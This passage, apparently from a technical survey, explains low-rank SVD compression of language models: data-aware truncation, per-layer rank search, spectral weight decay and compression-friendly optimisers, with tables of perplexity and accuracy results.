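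Speed improves less than memory use. A factorised layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one, and starting the second takes time. Andriianov and colleagues found that their factorised models ran faster than the originals only with large batches. A 500-million-parameter model compressed 1.89-fold ran 1.18 times as fast on a GPU at a batch size of 256.

### Why the weight error is not the loss error

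The theorem gives all input directions equal weight, but real inputs are much larger in some directions than others. Suppose W is diagonal with singular values 2 and 1, and a typical input has size 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. Dropping the smaller singular value changes the output by about 10, while dropping the larger one changes it by about 2.

Data-aware methods minimise the error in the layer's output, ‖WX − W_rX‖, where the columns of X are inputs from sample text. Qi and colleagues proved that the best W_r keeps the r strongest singular directions of the output matrix WX, and that its squared error is the sum of the squared singular values of WX beyond the first r. In the example, the singular values of WX are in the ratio 2 to 10, so the method keeps the direction that plain truncation drops.

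SVD-LLM, a widely used method, computes the same matrix differently. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) explains that SVD-LLM finds a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, truncates WS, and then undoes the multiplication by S. Since WS and WX have the same singular values and the same output directions, the two methods differ only in speed and numerical stability.

Output error still differs from loss error, because later layers may ignore part of the output. Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, use the vector δ of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A weight change ΔW alters the loss on one token by about δᵀΔWx, where x is the input. If x and δ are independent, the average square of this quantity is

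‖G^(1/2) ΔW A^(1/2)‖²,

where A is the average of xxᵀ and G is the average of δδᵀ. The best approximation comes from truncating G^(1/2)WA^(1/2) and undoing the two multiplications. Setting G to the identity gives the output error, and setting both matrices to the identity gives the plain weight error. If the loss in the example is ten times less sensitive to the second output than to the first, the two directions have strengths of 2 and 1, and the small singular value is again the cheaper one to drop.

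Estimating G and A well takes many samples. An earlier method of this kind fitted them to at most 256 gradients, one per text sequence, so the curvature estimate had a rank of at most 256 in a layer with millions of weights. Thoma and colleagues instead use every token, which gives about 524,000 samples from the same text. With 90% of the parameters kept, the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3-8B was 2,570 with the earlier method and 8.49 with theirs. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token.)

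### How much a finished language model tolerates

Thoma and colleagues compressed every linear layer of Llama 3-8B except the output layer. They either removed the same fraction of parameters from each layer or searched for a separate rank for each one. They measured accuracy as the average over six multiple-choice tests, on which guessing scores about 33%.

| Parameters kept | Perplexity, same fraction everywhere | Accuracy | Perplexity, searched ranks | Accuracy |
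|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.14 | 63.3% | 6.14 | 63.3% |
| 90% | 8.49 | 55.8% | 6.51 | 61.8% |
| 80% | 10.61 | 50.8% | 8.04 | 56.8% |
| 70% | 16.23 | 43.7% | 10.71 | 49.9% |
| 60% | 33.97 | 36.2% | 16.08 | 44.2% |

Compressing every layer equally discards much of the network's spectrum, because a square layer has to lose more than half its singular values before factoring it saves any parameters. Using different ranks for different layers avoids much of this loss. For example, cutting one in every seven equal-sized layers to 30% of its parameters reduces the total by 10% and leaves the other six layers untouched.

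Choosing each layer's rank well requires more than its spectrum, which shows how quickly the layer's own error grows as the rank falls but not how much the rest of the model depends on that layer. Thoma and colleagues first chose the ranks that minimised the total discarded squared singular values, measured as a fraction of each layer's own total. At 60% of parameters, this gave Llama 3-8B a perplexity of 65.70, about twice that of uniform compression. They then compressed each layer alone, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and scaled that layer's error accordingly, which lowered the perplexity to 27.56. Giving extra weight to errors in early layers, which later layers can amplify, lowered it to 16.08.

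Qi and colleagues found that in Mistral-7B, the layers whose outputs had the lowest effective rank, and so looked easiest to compress, tended to matter most to the model's overall performance.

The perplexities in the table also make compression look somewhat less harmful than it is, because the text used to estimate A and G came from WikiText2, the same collection as the test text. With searched ranks and 70% of the parameters kept, perplexity rose 1.7-fold on WikiText2 but 3.6-fold on C4, a collection of web text.

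### What happens when small singular values go

Staats and colleagues ranked the singular values of each matrix in the language model Pythia by size and split them into ten equal groups. They removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type and measured the rise in perplexity. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most in every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, removing groups of smaller values raised it steadily less. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing some of the middle groups.

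Their explanation depends on the shape of the matrix. A square random matrix has many singular values near zero, so the corresponding directions start out nearly inactive. In a random 4:1 matrix, the smallest singular value starts at about a third of the largest. Training can then store information by shrinking a direction, so a small singular value may reflect something the network learned.

Compression can also do more harm after fine-tuning than before it. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between random seeds, while removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They suggest that compressing a model after safety training could damage that training, but they tested only question answering.

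*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) truncated GPT-2's attention matrices to an eighth of their rank. In the trained model, this spread out the attention scores, raising their entropy by 33%, and made the representations of different words more alike. With random weights, truncation made the representations less alike, so an experiment on an untrained model would have been misleading about this effect.

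A network whose weights have barely moved from their random starting values is hard to compress. Staats and colleagues trained two versions of a small image classifier, one in the usual way and one with its outputs scaled up so that tiny weight changes were enough to fit the data. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values from three layers hardly affected the usual network but clearly lowered the accuracy of the other. They also tested a network whose first two layers were frozen at their random starting values. Removing 80% of the sum of the singular values from those layers reduced its accuracy to chance, while the accuracy of a fully trained network fell only from 53.5% to about 50%.

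### Spectral weight decay

Instead of compressing whatever spectrum training leaves behind, one can penalise the spectrum during training. The spectral weight decay of Andriianov and colleagues replaces the usual penalty on squared weights with a penalty on the nuclear norm. After each optimiser step, it takes the new weights Z = USVᵀ and computes

W ← Z − ηλUVᵀ,

which subtracts ηλ from every singular value. With ηλ = 0.01, singular values of 10 and 0.1 become 9.99 and 0.09. Ordinary weight decay with the same ηλ gives 9.9 and 0.099 and leaves their ratio at 100.

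Computing UVᵀ exactly would require an SVD at every step, so Andriianov and colleagues approximate it with the polynomial that Muon applies to its updates. A singular value smaller than ηλ can overshoot zero, while the exact method for a nuclear-norm penalty would stop it at zero. On a 124-million-parameter model, the exact method for the penalty reached about the same effective rank but a higher final validation loss.

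At λ = 0.7, this penalty reduced the mean effective rank of the 257-million-parameter LLaMA model by a factor of 2.17 while raising validation loss by 1.10%.

Andriianov and colleagues set a limit on the rise in validation loss and used SVD-LLM to compress the models as far as the limit allowed, leaving the embeddings and output layer uncompressed. With a 4% limit, the 500-million-parameter model compressed 1.89-fold after spectral weight decay and 1.14-fold after ordinary weight decay. A 4% limit is not strict, since it allows perplexity to rise by about 13% for a model with a loss of 3.1.

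The compression method still matters for a model trained with the penalty. On a 124-million-parameter model trained with λ = 1, plain truncated SVD raised the loss by 0.036 at 1.43-fold compression, while SVD-LLM raised it by 0.020 at 1.42-fold. SliceGPT, which removes rows and columns after a change of coordinates, raised it by 1.52 at only 1.22-fold.

Lower rank helped accuracy when the labels were unreliable. Andriianov and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 3,000 handwritten digits after randomising 60% of the labels. The network classified 64% of clean test images correctly with spectral weight decay and 46% with ordinary weight decay.

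### Effective rank as a compression threshold

In a model trained with λ = 1, Andriianov and colleagues could cut each matrix to its own effective rank with little loss of quality, but the loss rose sharply at lower ranks. Stable rank gave no such threshold, and a single dominant singular value can keep it near one. The four 100 × 100 spectra from the start show the difference between the two measures. Each original matrix stores 10,000 numbers, and the break-even rank is 50.

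| Singular values | Effective rank | Numbers stored at that rank | Squared strength lost | Stable rank, rounded | Squared strength lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 100 | 20,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| One of 10, ninety-nine of 1 | 88 | 17,600 | 6% | 2 | 49% |
| σ_i = 1/i | 40 | 8,000 | 0.9% | 2 | 24% |
| Ten of 1, ninety of 0.005 | 13 | 2,600 | 0.02% | 10 | 0.02% |

Cutting to the effective rank loses little in every row, but it saves memory only in the last two rows. The experiment also tested the rule only on a spectrum that the penalty had already concentrated, so the rule is untested on many other kinds of spectrum.

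Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues (2026) offer some further support in *SigmaScale*. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B after multiplying the rows and columns of each matrix by learned factors. The factors lowered the effective rank, and the size of this reduction correlated strongly with the compression loss. But they trained the factors to lower that same loss, so the correlation doesn't show that effective rank would predict compressibility in an unmodified model.

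Experiments with Muon give independent evidence against using stable rank to predict compressibility. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) found in *NuMuon* that Muon kept a somewhat higher stable rank than AdamW in a language model's feed-forward layers. Yet with two of three compression methods, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with Muon had lower perplexity after 40% compression than the same model trained with AdamW.

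### Choosing a training method for compressibility

Dolatabadi and colleagues also changed the optimiser itself. Their version of Muon, NuMuon, updates only the strongest singular directions of the momentum, starting with all of them and ending with a quarter. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter model with each optimiser and compressed it by 40% with SVD-LLM:

| Optimiser | Perplexity before compression | Perplexity after |
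|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 18.75 | 27.94 |
| Muon | 15.39 | 26.39 |
| NuMuon | 17.56 | 19.18 |

NuMuon keeps only part of Muon's advantage before compression, but its model is by far the best afterwards. Restricting the updates too much makes the uncompressed model worse. When a smaller model's updates were limited to 5% of the directions throughout training, 80% compression raised its perplexity only from 29.1 to 31.9, but Muon's perplexity before compression was far lower, at 19.2.

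*SLORR* (González-Martínez and Liu, 2026) uses the penalty (σ_1 + σ_2 + ...)² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + ...), which doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. Minimizing this penalty by gradient descent enlarges singular values above (σ_1² + σ_2² + ...) / (σ_1 + σ_2 + ...) and shrinks those below it. For singular values of 3, 1 and 1, this threshold is 11/5 = 2.2, so the 3 grows and the others shrink. In language models with 135 and 560 million parameters, the penalty added less than 1% to training time, and the models kept much more of their performance after compression than models trained without it.

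The learning rate is a less direct tool. Large learning rates make networks easier to prune, and in tests by Barsbey and colleagues they gave a combination of prunability and robustness at least as good as changing the batch size, momentum or weight penalties. But pruning removes neurons rather than singular values, and a learning rate that helps compression may increase the loss. The schedule may also matter. Han and colleagues found that longer training did not lower the rank of attention matrices, but models trained with a learning rate that stayed constant for much of the run had lower ranks than models trained with a cosine schedule. They conjecture that the schedule caused the difference.

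Weight decay at the usual strength of 0.1 left the attention products of a 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly full rank. An explicit penalty is therefore the most practical choice for anyone who controls pretraining, since it acts on the spectrum without making compressibility depend on the step size. The evidence for such penalties in language models covers only models of up to about half a billion parameters, and the penalties do not suit every optimiser. With Muon, Andriianov and colleagues could lower the effective rank substantially only with a steep rise in validation loss.

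Spectral weight decay works much less well when it is added to a finished model. Andriianov and colleagues fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter model with it for 1,000 steps, which lowered the model's effective rank by 15.9% and raised its validation loss by 2.46%. Data-aware truncation with a separate rank for each layer works better for such models. On Llama 3-8B, it removed 10% of the parameters and raised perplexity on WikiText2 by 6%.
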